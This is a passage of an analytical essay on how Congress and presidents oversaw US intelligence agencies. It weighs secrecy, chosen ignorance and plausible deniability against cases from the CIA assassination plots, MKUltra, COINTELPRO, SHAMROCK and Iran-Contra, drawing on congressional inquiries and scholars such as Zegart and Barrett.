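Rivals are most useful when they want different things, but a compartment can exclude those most likely to object. In the audit example, a rival with only about a 6 percent chance of exposing the misconduct would restore deterrence, but excluding that rival removes the whole benefit.

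Some scholars of public administration doubt that agencies often disobey their overseers. They argue that outright sabotage by senior officials is extremely rare in modern democracies, and that a decision by a minister with political support nearly always stands, even if officials dislike it. A more ordinary difficulty is that ministers have time for only a tiny fraction of what their departments do.

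This evidence helps correct models in which every agency is scheming. It is weaker evidence about secret programmes, because scholars can count only the sabotage that was discovered, and because an official who controls what the minister knows may not need to disobey.

### How secrecy silences the alarms

The main objection to relying on alarms is that classification removes most of the people who would sound them. Companies study a regulator's every decision, but few outsiders know what an intelligence service is doing. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon that intelligence is "a black box". He contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital where Washington Post journalists investigated and exposed poor conditions.

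Interest groups are scarce too. Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, about 4 percent, were concerned with foreign policy of any kind. Contractors could lobby publicly for the F-22 fighter, but those that built spy satellites had to do so privately. The people harmed by a covert operation are usually foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and may not know which government was responsible.

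Secrecy also weakens the penalty for misconduct. Peter Hoekstra, a former chair of the House intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon that he often used public hearings and press conferences to embarrass officials when he oversaw education and labour policy, but had to be much more careful on intelligence. Grossman and Simon think that shaming officials in private can still deter misconduct. But if discovery is less likely and punishment is milder, the expected penalty is lower.

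Those who think alarms can still work reply that officers inside the agencies can sound them, because they know about their own programmes and can go to a committee, an inspector general or the press. An officer who risks a career to complain also meets Lupia and McCubbins's condition of costly action, so a committee has some reason to take the complaint seriously. But the same risk keeps other officers quiet. Representative Rush Holt said whistle-blowing "is not a respected tradition in the intelligence community".

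Rival services may know about an operation because they supply aircraft, intercepts or cover for it. Foreign partners have their own records and answer to their own governments, but they depend on the agency for intelligence and commonly promise not to pass on what they receive, so they have little reason to complain to another country's legislature. Foreign adversaries have less reason to keep quiet. The public and most of Congress learned about the U-2 flights because the Soviet Union shot one of the planes down.

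All these alternatives depend partly on choices the agency makes. It can run an operation without involving a partner or a rival service, and it can limit how many officers know about it. The operations it most wants to hide are therefore the least likely to alert its overseers.

### Barrett's research on Congress and the early CIA

Barrett's book provides some evidence on whether alarms worked before Congress had permanent intelligence committees. Historians had assumed that Congress barely supervised the CIA in its first years, partly because they thought the records were lost or classified, or had never existed. Barrett searched archives for ten years and found material in legislators' personal papers and in the work diaries of Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the CIA's relations with Congress for most of the period.

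Snider reports that CIA directors appeared before congressional committees far more often than scholars had realised. In 1958 Allen Dulles appeared 27 times before 16 different committees. The committees that oversaw the CIA supported its rapid growth between 1949 and 1953, knowing that covert action took almost two-thirds of its resources and personnel, so a lack of resistance from them in this period may have reflected agreement with the agency.

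Congress's attention to the CIA came in bursts. *Police Patrols vs. Fire Alarms* (2004), a conference paper based on deceased legislators' papers, compares congressional oversight of the agency in 1950, 1955 and 1958. Oversight was by far the most vigorous in 1958, but it was never systematic in that era. This fits McCubbins and Schwartz's account, in which Congress reacts to events.

Most of the events that prompted hearings were public, so Congress could learn of them without the CIA. Committees demanded explanations when the agency seemed to have missed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. A covert operation that failed quietly, or succeeded by illegal means, would not have prompted the same demands.

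Barrett also found signs that the threat of oversight affected the executive branch. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to let two independent commissions examine the CIA, largely to keep Senator Joseph McCarthy's investigators away from it. In 1956 a Senate committee approved a proposal by Senator Mike Mansfield for a joint congressional committee on intelligence. Eisenhower responded by creating his own board of consultants to monitor the agency, hoping to stop the full Senate from approving the proposal. Snider asks why the administration would try so hard to avoid oversight if it was ineffective.

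That is reasonable evidence that a threat of oversight can have effects even when Congress does not act on it. But Eisenhower placed his board of consultants inside the White House, so Congress probably learned little from it. The threat may have improved supervision of the CIA while leaving Congress largely out of it.

The record on particular operations is much thinner. Dulles first told a member of Congress about the U-2 in December 1955, a year after the programme began, over cocktails at Senator Leverett Saltonstall's townhouse. He briefed the leaders of the CIA subcommittees a few weeks later and left them to decide whom else to tell. Nobody told the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn. After the plane was shot down, Dulles testified to several committees without revealing that Eisenhower had personally approved the flights over the Soviet Union.

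Barrett found no record that the CIA briefed Congress in advance about a specific covert action before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He speculates that the subcommittees' leaders would have heard about the 1954 overthrow of Guatemala's government, because there was already public speculation about the CIA's role. He found no record of contact with Congress about the 1953 operation that restored the Shah of Iran to power. A director who briefed senators over drinks might have told someone about Iran without leaving a record, so the lack of records does not prove that Congress was unaware.

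## The view that overseers often choose not to know

Some overseers lack information because they never asked for it. During the Senate's debate on Mike Mansfield's plan for a joint committee on intelligence, Mansfield asked how often the subcommittees responsible for the CIA met its officials. Senator Leverett Saltonstall answered that the armed services subcommittee met them at least twice a year and the appropriations subcommittee at least once. He said CIA officials were willing to talk, and that the problem was "our reluctance, if you will, to seek information and knowledge" that he personally would rather not have, unless American lives might depend on it.

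The Church Committee's *The Dulles Era, 1953-1961*, which reprinted this exchange in 1976, says that members "often preferred not knowing" about the agency's activities. The Senate rejected Mansfield's plan in April 1956 by 59 to 27, and more than a dozen of its original co-sponsors voted against it. The committee's investigators thought senior members' opposition was decisive. Those members did not want their own committees to lose jurisdiction over the CIA, so the vote may show a wish to keep power as much as to stay ignorant.

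### Why members of Congress gain little from oversight

Zegart accepts that administrations withhold information, but argues that much of the weakness of intelligence oversight comes from Congress. Members know too little about intelligence and have too little control over the agencies' budgets. She traces both problems to members' desire for re-election and committees' efforts to protect their jurisdictions. She thinks oversight would probably not improve much even if the executive told Congress everything, because members would not know what to ask and could not credibly threaten to cut a budget.

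Intelligence work takes much of a member's time, and the member can't discuss it with voters. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on the committee. Anderson (2011), reviewing her book in *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, adds that an administration can leak a success and take the credit, but a scandal also damages the members who attended the briefings. He cites anecdotal evidence that members prefer briefings to be few, general and unrecorded.

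Zegart counted the hearings held by fifteen House and Senate committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in all but one of those years. She also compared bills, length of service and staff.

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings, 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Oversight 91 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
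| Senators serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| Representatives serving ten years or more | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% (40 to 34) | Armed Services up 59%, Banking roughly level |

Anderson points out that bad oversight produces hearings and bills too, so he treats these counts only as a sign of how much attention a committee pays. The gap in bills probably also reflects the committees' different jobs, since a commerce committee writes law for whole industries.

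The figures on length of service partly reflect term limits. The House has limited members of its intelligence committee to about eight years since 1977, and the Senate had a limit until 2005, so few members could have served ten years. A better sign of reluctance is that most members of the House committee stayed four years or less.

Short service matters because members start with little knowledge of intelligence. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked in an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the armed services committees' members typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years on the committee.

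Many people say Congress adopted the limits to stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart doubts this, because Congress never applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees. She thinks the limits suit members who want to move on to committees that do more for their districts.

The House still limits members' service on the committee to four Congresses out of six, with an exception for the chair and the senior minority member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*, updated in August 2025. When Representative Mike Turner lost the chair in January 2025, he had to leave the committee because his time as an ordinary member had run out, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

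Zegart also argues that the committees have become less attractive to powerful members. The share of Senate committee members who held top posts elsewhere in the chamber, such as party leader or committee chair, fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 33 percent in 2007. But her table shows 35 percent for 1977, so 1987 may have been an unusual year. The House figures support her argument better. They stayed between 44 and 47 percent in the three earlier counts, then fell to 25 percent in 2007.

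Her most direct evidence that overseers choose not to know is a committee staff member's estimate that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified documents available to them. This is one person's estimate, but nobody was withholding the documents.

### One committee authorises and another pays

In Congress, the intelligence committees authorise intelligence programmes, and the defence subcommittees of the appropriations committees fund them in separate bills. For 2010 the Senate subcommittee had 19 members and 7 professional staff to handle $636 billion, of which intelligence was less than a tenth. Senator Kit Bond, vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said the subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

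An agency that loses in one committee can therefore appeal to the other. In an interview with Farrell before the 2022 elections, Zegart compared this to a child asking dad after mom says no. Secrecy makes the tactic easier, because few people outside the two committees can object in public.

In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the intelligence committee had twice voted to end a secret satellite programme and that the appropriations committees had overruled it. The New York Times reported that the programme's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

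The intelligence committee knew about those problems and still lost to the appropriators, so the case shows a lack of power more than a lack of knowledge. But a member who expects to lose has less reason to spend evenings reading in a secure room.

The 9/11 Commission recommended giving each intelligence committee the power both to authorize intelligence spending and to appropriate the money. The Senate rejected this, 73 to 24. Every member of its appropriations committee opposed it except Mike DeWine, who also sat on the intelligence committee and so would have kept his power over intelligence appropriations.

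Incentives of this kind change slowly, but the Senate committee's performance seems to have varied a good deal. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), a former deputy staff director of the committee recalls that it worked well in the 1980s under David Boren and William Cohen, who kept party politics out of its work and hired staff for their expertise, mostly from the intelligence agencies. After they left, he writes, later chairmen hired for political loyalty and the committee quickly became less effective.

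He worked for the committee, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it, and his claim that it would probably have detected the 9/11 plot is speculation. Still, the term limits and divided budget also existed under Boren, so the choices of a few leaders may matter more than Zegart's argument suggests.

### Plausible deniability as a bargain

Presidents also have reasons not to know. A 1948 government directive, quoted in the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, required the CIA to plan covert operations so that the United States "can plausibly disclaim" responsibility if outsiders uncovered them. Plausible deniability of this kind protects a government from foreign accusations. It can also protect a leader from accusations at home, if officials arrange matters so that the leader can credibly deny knowing of or ordering an operation.

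A leader who reduces his blame by not knowing gives up control in exchange. Suppose a president takes 10 units of blame for a failed operation if he knew about it and 4 if he didn't, and that asking questions would let him stop half of the operations that were going to fail. For every two such operations, a president who asks stops one and takes 10 units of blame for the other. A president who doesn't ask takes 4 for each, or 8 in all, so he is better off not asking even though his questions would have prevented half the failures.

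With these invented figures, an overseer benefits from asking only if it would prevent more than 60 percent of the failures. A president who can cancel an operation with a phone call might prevent that many. A member of Congress who hears about a covert action but can't veto it probably won't, so not asking is even more tempting to people with little power to act on what they learn.

The arrangement also makes it hard for an agency to know what it is allowed to do. Suppose an officer in the rifles example tells the president that the service has "found other suppliers", without saying that they are smugglers. The officer thinks the president is equally likely to approve or forbid using smugglers. A president who approves will say nothing, to keep his deniability. A president who would forbid it has an even chance of understanding the hint and objecting. If he doesn't understand it, he will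 also say nothing.

In 100 such conversations, the president would say nothing in 75, and in 25 of those he would have forbidden the plan if he had understood it. An officer who treats silence as permission would be wrong one time in three. The error would be more common if some presidents understood the hint and disliked it, but kept quiet because an objection would prove that they knew. The officer could ask directly, but the answer would destroy the deniability that the vague language was meant to protect.

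If the story comes out, the president can say nobody told him, and the service can say he approved. A vague remark followed by silence fits both accounts, and each side has a reason to prefer its own.

The Senate investigators who examined the CIA's plots to kill foreign leaders had this difficulty. The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* urged caution because much of the evidence was ambiguous or conflicting and three presidents could no longer speak for themselves. Time's *Plots Written in Disappearing Ink* reported that the investigators could not establish that any president had authorised the plots. Because the operations were meant to be deniable, this is not strong evidence that no president did.

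Since then, the law has made this bargain harder for covert action by requiring the president to sign a written finding. But a finding can be broad, and a president can still avoid asking how officers are carrying it out.

An administration may also want Congress to know. Anderson thinks this is the best hope for stronger oversight, because a president who has fully briefed Congress in advance can share the blame if something goes wrong. He cites press and insider accounts that Leon Panetta, as CIA director, insisted on fuller briefings so that congressional leaders could not later deny knowing about controversial actions.

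### The view from inside the CIA

John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer from 1976 to 2009 who became the agency's top legal adviser, makes a similar point in an essay for the Hoover Institution. He writes that CIA staff understood that candour with Congress gave them some protection from later attack. Apart from Iran-Contra, he never saw evidence of a deliberate policy to withhold information from the committees or mislead them. He instead blames "a failure to communicate".

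In Rizzo's account, the duty to report a new finding was clear, but the duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about everything else was not. The CIA wrote its own criteria for what to report. The committees were reluctant to commit to firm rules, and their staff sometimes asked why the agency was wasting their time with trivia. Rizzo says this strengthened the position of colleagues who wanted to tell Congress less.

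He also describes a conflict between reporting fully and reporting promptly. In the years after the 9/11 attacks, the CIA's secret transfer of a suspected terrorist went badly wrong. The first reports from the field were incomplete and partly contradictory, so managers waited for better ones. After several days they sent the committees a preliminary written account, which turned out to contain errors. The committees accused the agency of informing them late and then misleading them.

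Rizzo concedes that the CIA failed in its duties to Congress "far too often", usually because it forgot to follow up or didn't know what the standard required. He was well placed to know whether the CIA had a general policy of hiding things from Congress, but he also took part in the dealings he is defending. And officers can hide things without such a policy.

*The CIA's Truth Problem* (The Nation, 2009) describes a case of this kind. From 1995 the CIA worked with Peru's air force to shoot down aircraft suspected of carrying cocaine. In April 2001 the operation killed an American missionary and her baby daughter. The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, reported that officers had violated the presidential orders controlling the operation and had hidden this from Congress, the Justice Department and the National Security Council. Seven years after the deaths, Representative Peter Hoekstra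 published a few paragraphs of the report.

The article also blames Congress, which it calls "stone deaf and derelict" in overseeing the CIA. It quotes Senator John Stennis, who advised colleagues to protect the agency and "shut your eyes some, and take what is coming". A committee that rarely asks hard questions may make deception easier, but officials are still responsible for how they answer the questions they do get.

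### How to tell chosen ignorance from deception

Chosen ignorance can explain why an overseer never asked a question, but not why an agency gave a false answer to a question the overseer did ask. Distinguishing these cases requires the overseer's dated requests, the agency's replies, and the agency's internal notes on what to disclose or withhold.

| What the overseer did | What the agency did | What internal notes show | Likely explanation |
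|---|---|---|---|
| Declined a briefing or left papers unread | Offered the information | No plan to withhold it | Chosen ignorance |
| Asked nothing, having never heard of the programme | Said nothing | A decision not to tell the overseer | Concealment |
| Asked a specific question | Gave a false answer | Officials knew the truth | Deception |
| Asked a specific question | Gave a false answer | Officials believed it | Error |
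| Asked to be kept informed | Reported late or incompletely | Confusion about the facts or the rules | Failure to communicate |

Saltonstall's statement belongs in the first row, because he said the CIA was willing to answer and he preferred not to ask. The case of Richard Helms, the former CIA director, belongs in the third. He received a two-year suspended sentence in 1977 on a charge of deceiving Congress about President Richard Nixon's orders to overthrow Chile's government. Senators had questioned him, so a lack of curiosity on their part does not explain his answers. Rizzo's account of the failed transfer would fit the last row, but checking it would require the field reports and the managers' messages from those days.

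When a committee doesn't request information, that alone is weak evidence that it preferred not to know, because it may have had no idea there was anything to ask about. To show that the ignorance was chosen, a historian needs some sign that the overseer had a chance to learn more and declined it.

Spoken briefings can make the test impossible to apply. Rizzo notes that CIA officials often had to choose between briefing the committees quickly by word of mouth and writing a report, which took longer but documented what they had said and when. Members who want to avoid blame may prefer spoken briefings too.

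In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, accused the CIA of lying to her about the torture of suspected terrorists. The Nation saw the alleged lie as part of a long history of CIA deception, while Anderson remembered her "twisting and squirming" to avoid admitting that officials had briefed her on waterboarding. A full record of what officials told her, made at the time, could have shown who was right.

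## Whether agencies acted alone in covert programmes from the 1950s to Iran-Contra

Congress often can't tell whether an intelligence service has deceived the president or helped him deceive everyone else, because in both cases the service hides the operation and the president says he knew nothing about it.

If agencies defeat oversight by controlling information, presidents should have neither ordered nor known about some secret Cold War programmes. If instead leaders prefer not to know, officials should mostly have been doing what presidents wanted, with few written orders to prove it. Between 1975 and 1994, investigators opened enough files to compare several programmes.

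### The assassination plots

On 22 December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied inside the United States on opponents of the Vietnam War. President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to investigate. Haines (1998) writes in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* that Ford then complicated matters by hinting that the CIA had been involved in attempts to kill foreign leaders.

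The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) draws on sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses and covers five cases.

| Target | What American officials did | What happened | Finding on who authorised a killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrice Lumumba, Congo, 1960 | Sent poison to the CIA's station | Congolese rivals killed him in 1961 | CIA director Allen Dulles did; unproven for President Eisenhower |
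| Fidel Castro, Cuba, 1960–65 | Plotted with gangsters and Cuban exiles | The plots failed | The CIA's head of covert operations did, and probably Dulles; not enough evidence against any president |
| Rafael Trujillo, Dominican Republic, 1961 | Gave pistols and rifles to dissidents | Dissidents shot him | President Kennedy knew of the dissidents' intention by early May 1961, and later cabled that the US could not condone assassination |
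| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam, 1963 | Supported a coup by generals | He died in the coup | No American official did |
| General René Schneider, Chile, 1970 | Encouraged and armed coup plotters | He died after a kidnapping attempt | No American official did, though President Nixon had ordered the CIA to promote a coup |

The Castro plots are the best evidence that CIA officers misled their superiors. Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations, testified that he and a colleague told Dulles about the gangsters "circumlocutiously". He assumed that Dulles would tell Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy in the same roundabout way, but he never checked. Bissell often discussed Cuba with White House officials but did not mention the plot to them.

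John McCone replaced Dulles in 1961. Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell, did not tell McCone about the gangster plot until August 1963, and then gave the impression that it had ended before McCone became director. Helms and William Harvey, who ran the gangster operation, said that Dulles had already approved it. Harvey also testified that he did not tell McCone in April 1962 because the plan had not got far enough, or in August 1962 because he had by then decided to end it.

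Some officials made false statements as well. In May 1962 CIA officers told the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, that the agency had tried to have Castro killed before the Bay of Pigs invasion and had since stopped. The Church Committee found that one of these officers knew the operation was still going on. Helms later denied to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that AM/LASH, a Cuban working with the CIA, had been part of an assassination plot. He conceded to the committee that his denial was untrue.

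Helms also said nothing about the plots to the Warren Commission, which investigated President Kennedy's murder, because nobody there asked the precise question. Dulles, a member of the commission, did not tell his colleagues about the plots either.

Officials who learned of the CIA's assassination work asked very little about it. Robert Kennedy was reportedly angry that the CIA had not consulted him and told it to ask before using gangsters again, but there is no evidence that he told it to stop trying to kill people. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, learned in early 1961 that the CIA was developing a general ability to carry out assassinations and did not object. Nobody banned assassination in writing until 1972, when Helms, by then director, did so within the agency.

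The attorney general's briefing supports two of the three views, because the CIA gave him a false account and he did not ask the questions or give the orders that an overseer who disapproved of assassination would have.

### Why the Church Committee could not settle who gave the orders

The committee offered two explanations for the lack of clear presidential orders. The CIA might have acted without authority, or presidents might have given orders and hidden them. Because of plausible deniability, the committee's investigators had too little proof to choose between the two.

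Officials also disagreed about what presidents and their advisers meant by phrases such as "getting rid of" Castro. Helms took them as permission to kill Castro, while McCone wrote in 1967 that they meant replacing the Cuban government. Bissell thought an assassination needed formal and explicit approval, though he too took part in the plots.

In 1970 Nixon put Helms under similar pressure to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. This time Helms did not take it as permission to kill anyone. He testified that the pressure was no weaker, but that he had already decided the CIA would have no part in assassination while he was director.

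The evidence on Lumumba comes closest to implicating a president. Robert Johnson, a member of the National Security Council staff, testified that he understood Eisenhower to order the killing at a meeting on 18 August 1960. Others who attended the council's meetings remembered no such order, and the minutes do not settle whether he gave one. About a week later the Special Group, a White House committee that approved covert actions, declined to rule out any activity that might help in "getting rid of" Lumumba. Dulles then cabled the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was considered "in high quarters" to be "an urgent and prime objective".

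The committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but found too much contrary testimony to conclude that he had. CIA officers in the Congo believed they had presidential approval, but had only heard this from other officers. Bissell, one of the sources, assumed that Dulles had passed it on.

The case against the presidents over Castro relied on a weaker chain of assumptions. It assumed that Dulles knew the true nature of the plot, went privately to each president, and described it vaguely enough to avoid the word "assassination" but clearly enough for the president to understand. If each assumption had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, all three would be true only about a third of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, but it illustrates why the committee would not treat Bissell's guess as proof.

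On 15 September 1970 Nixon ordered the CIA to promote a coup in Chile. He hid the operation from the 40 Committee, which had succeeded the Special Group in reviewing covert actions, by telling the CIA not to consult it.

Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, testified that he shut down the coup effort at a meeting with Thomas Karamessines, the CIA's head of covert operations, on 15 October. Karamessines testified that the effort continued with White House approval. The CIA's memorandum of the meeting fits parts of both accounts. It records a decision to warn one plotter, General Roberto Viaux, against acting too soon, but also an instruction to keep up the pressure on Allende. The next day CIA headquarters cabled its station in Chile that overthrowing Allende by a coup was "firm and continuing policy".

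Kissinger pointed out that the CIA wrote the memorandum and had a strong incentive to preserve as much authority as it could. Karamessines's calendar shows a meeting with Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, on 19 October. That morning the station had reported a plan to begin a coup by kidnapping Schneider, the army's commander. Haig remembered neither the meeting nor the plan. The committee had no access to Nixon's or Kissinger's calendars and had not been able to question Nixon.

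Missing papers made the problem worse. In 1967 a newspaper column about plots against Castro prompted President Lyndon Johnson to ask Helms for the facts. Helms had the CIA's inspector general investigate, kept the finished report, and ordered the working papers destroyed. Eight years later the report gave Senate investigators many of their leads, but they could not check it against the working papers.

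The Ford administration told the committee that it had produced all the relevant documents. This was untrue, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified records. The CIA had withheld records of $35,000 in payments to help Schneider's killers flee Chile. The committee therefore judged the CIA's part in the affair without important evidence of what the agency did afterwards. But the payments don't show whether Nixon or Kissinger knew about the kidnapping plan in advance.

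The White House also tried to stop the findings from coming out. The CIA had given the committee access to its secret files in return for a chance to review the draft. After that review, the agency's director, William Colby, urged Ford to block publication. On a White House memorandum, Ford ticked the option "that no report be published" (National Security Archive, 2025). Senator Church refused to withdraw the report. Three months after it appeared, Ford issued an order forbidding government employees to engage in political assassination.

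### "Rogue elephant" or obedient servant?

In July 1975, during the inquiry, Church told reporters that the CIA might have been behaving like "a rogue elephant on a rampage". If he was right, presidents had lost control of the agency. The House inquiry under Otis Pike concluded nearly the opposite.

The Pike Committee's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992) describes the CIA as "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and his national security adviser. The House voted in January 1976 to keep the report secret until the White House could censor it. But the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr obtained a copy, and the Village Voice, a New York weekly, printed most of it the next month.

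Pike's staff read all the 40 Committee's records of approvals from 1965 to 1975. The CIA submitted 88 percent of the projects, but the Pike Committee warned against concluding that the agency was acting on its own initiative, because presidents and their advisers often told it to draft proposals for things they already wanted. Most of the paramilitary projects, the most expensive kind, originated outside the CIA, which carried out many of them despite its own objections.

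In one case an American ambassador wanted to give money to friendly politicians before an election in an allied country. The CIA station there reported that money was not the problem. The ambassador persuaded the national security adviser to put him, instead of the CIA, in charge, and the United States spent about $10 million on parties, affiliated groups and 21 candidates.

The 40 Committee did little to supervise these projects. It had one full-time professional on its staff, and its members often voted by telephone, sometimes with very little detail about the proposal. It held one formal meeting in 1972 and none in the following two years. Often its members simply learned that the president had already started an operation.

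Pike's survey of the 40 Committee's records could not reveal which projects the CIA's director had withheld, because he decided which of the agency's own projects were sensitive enough to send to the committee. The survey also began in 1965, so it covered only the last year of the Castro plots. The committee's records of approvals would also have omitted Nixon's order for a coup in Chile, because he had told the CIA to hide it from the committee.

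The two inquiries therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Pike showed that the CIA usually obeyed presidents on the projects it submitted for approval, while Church found officers who had not asked for approval. By the time it finished in 1976, the Church Committee was also describing the intelligence agencies as instruments for presidents "to use and sometimes to abuse".

### MKUltra

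There is much less evidence that a president was behind the CIA's MKUltra experiments. Helms proposed the programme in 1953 and Dulles approved it, but no known record shows that a president approved it too. Dulles also exempted much of the work from the CIA's normal contracts and audits, so fewer people inside the agency had reason to ask about it.

CIA officers and their contractors gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. In November 1953 they put it in the drink of Frank Olson, an Army scientist, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. His family did not learn about the drug until 1975.

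In 1963 the CIA's inspector general, John Earman, examined MKUltra and found that its managers deliberately kept few records and were still arranging for drugs to be tested on unwitting people in apartments the CIA paid for. He recommended ending these tests. The agency suspended them, although Richard Helms, its deputy director for plans, argued that they should continue. The inspection shows that an internal inspector with access to an agency's staff and premises could find out about a programme with few written records. But Earman reported to the CIA's director, so his findings did not reach Congress.

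Helms ordered the files destroyed in 1973, shortly before he left the CIA. When the Rockefeller Commission and the Church Committee investigated two years later, they had Earman's report, a few other papers and the memories of officials, several of whom said they remembered little.

In 1977 a request for government records under the Freedom of Information Act led CIA staff to seven boxes of mostly financial papers in a records centre. The officers who destroyed the main files in 1973 had missed these boxes because the office's budget section had stored them separately.

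Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, described the discovery to a Senate hearing that August. The papers covered 149 subprojects and identified 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and prisons. Investigators could now tell whom the CIA had paid and often for what, but rarely who had received the drugs or what had happened to those people afterwards.

The case is stronger evidence than the assassination plots that control of information defeats oversight. The CIA's leaders started the programme, limited its records and destroyed most of them. The agency's files contained a report calling for part of the work to stop, but no outside overseer knew to ask for it.

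### COINTELPRO and SHAMROCK

The FBI ran COINTELPRO from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt American political groups, beginning with the Communist Party and later including the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, get people dismissed and turn allies against each other. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a package containing secret recordings and a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Senate investigators later counted 2,370 actions that FBI headquarters had approved.

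J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, kept some of his superiors partly informed. He described parts of the campaign against the Communist Party to Eisenhower's cabinet and to attorneys general, and later told attorneys general about some of the work against the Klan. The investigators found no similar reports on the campaigns against black organisations and the student left. Officials who read his letters could have asked what else he was doing, but apparently didn't.

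The people the FBI harmed could not easily complain, because it sent its letters anonymously. In March 1971 a group of antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers and members of Congress. One document carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Hoover ended the programme the next month. A television reporter, Carl Stern, then sued for records explaining the word and obtained the first in December 1973.

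Under a programme called SHAMROCK, American telegraph companies gave military codebreakers copies of international telegrams from 1945. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the arrangement when it was founded in 1952. The companies worried about breaking the law. In 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, assured them that President Harry Truman approved, and Forrestal's successor repeated the assurance in 1949. Senate investigators found no sign that any president after Truman knew about the programme.

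The Church Committee's staff did much of the work of uncovering SHAMROCK, the NSA programme that copied telegrams. Britt Snider, the CIA historian, was then a lawyer with the committee, and he noticed a reference in the Rockefeller Commission's papers to an office in New York where the NSA did the copying. The NSA gave the investigators little information until a newspaper reported part of the story. The secretary of defense ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while Congress was still investigating it, and Church made the findings public that November over President Ford's objections.

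Snider's discovery was a form of police-patrol oversight, but he could make it only because scandals elsewhere had led to a committee with the staff and authority to investigate. No congressional committee had exposed the arrangement in the previous three decades.

### Iran-Contra: two secret operations

Iran-Contra tested the permanent committees and notification rules that Congress had adopted after the scandals of the 1970s.

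In October 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from supporting military operations by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The staff of the National Security Council took over the work. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, arranged money and weapons through companies run by Richard Secord, a retired general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. North worked for Robert McFarlane, President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, and from December 1985 for McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter.

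Through the other operation, Reagan wanted to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon by groups with ties to Iran's government. In August and September 1985 Israel sent Iran 504 American anti-tank missiles with the administration's consent, and the kidnappers released one hostage. The CIA helped with another shipment that November. Its deputy director, John McMahon, then insisted on a presidential finding, and Reagan signed one in December that was meant to authorise what the CIA had already done. Congress outlawed such retroactive findings in 1991.

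On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a further finding, which allowed the United States to sell weapons to Iran directly. In it, he instructed the CIA's director, William Casey, not to notify Congress until Reagan said otherwise. Congress did not learn of the finding for ten months. The secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, had both argued against the sales, but neither told the intelligence committees.

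Secord's companies charged Iran much more than they paid the US government for the weapons. Congressional investigators later calculated a profit of about $16.1 million, of which about $3.8 million went to the contras. This transfer, which became known as the diversion, used money from an operation the president had approved to fund one that Congress had tried to stop.

| | Arms sales to Iran | Staff support for the contras | The diversion |
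|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Approved them | Favoured helping the contras; how much detail he knew is disputed | No proof that he knew |
| Poindexter | Knew | Knew | Approved it |
| Casey | Knew | Knew | North said he knew; Casey died in May 1987 |
| Shultz and Weinberger | Knew and objected | Knew in part | No evidence that they knew |
| Intelligence committees | Not told | Asked and received false denials | Not told |

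Poindexter told Congress in July 1987, "I made a very deliberate decision not to ask the President" about the diversion. He said he wanted Reagan to be able to deny knowing about it if it leaked. He also believed that Reagan would have approved. North testified that he had sent his superiors several memoranda seeking the president's approval and had assumed that Reagan gave it.

If Poindexter told the truth, he deceived Reagan while trying to serve him. He guessed what Reagan wanted and made the decision for him, which denied Reagan the chance to refuse. But Poindexter was loyal to Reagan and had a motive to protect him, so his testimony alone can't prove that Reagan did not know.

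Congress had asked about the contras well before the affair became public. Newspapers wrote about North's activities in the summer of 1985, and committee chairmen questioned McFarlane, who replied in writing that the staff was obeying the law. In August 1986 North met members of the House intelligence committee and denied raising money for the contras or giving them military advice. The committee's chairman, Lee Hamilton, accepted the assurances, and Poindexter afterwards sent North a computer message that said "Well done".

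These denials differ from the silence about the Castro plots because Congress had received a warning and asked a specific question, and officials who knew the answer gave a false one. The committee could also have demanded North's records or questioned other people under oath, but it did neither.

### How Iran-Contra came out, and what the inquiries found

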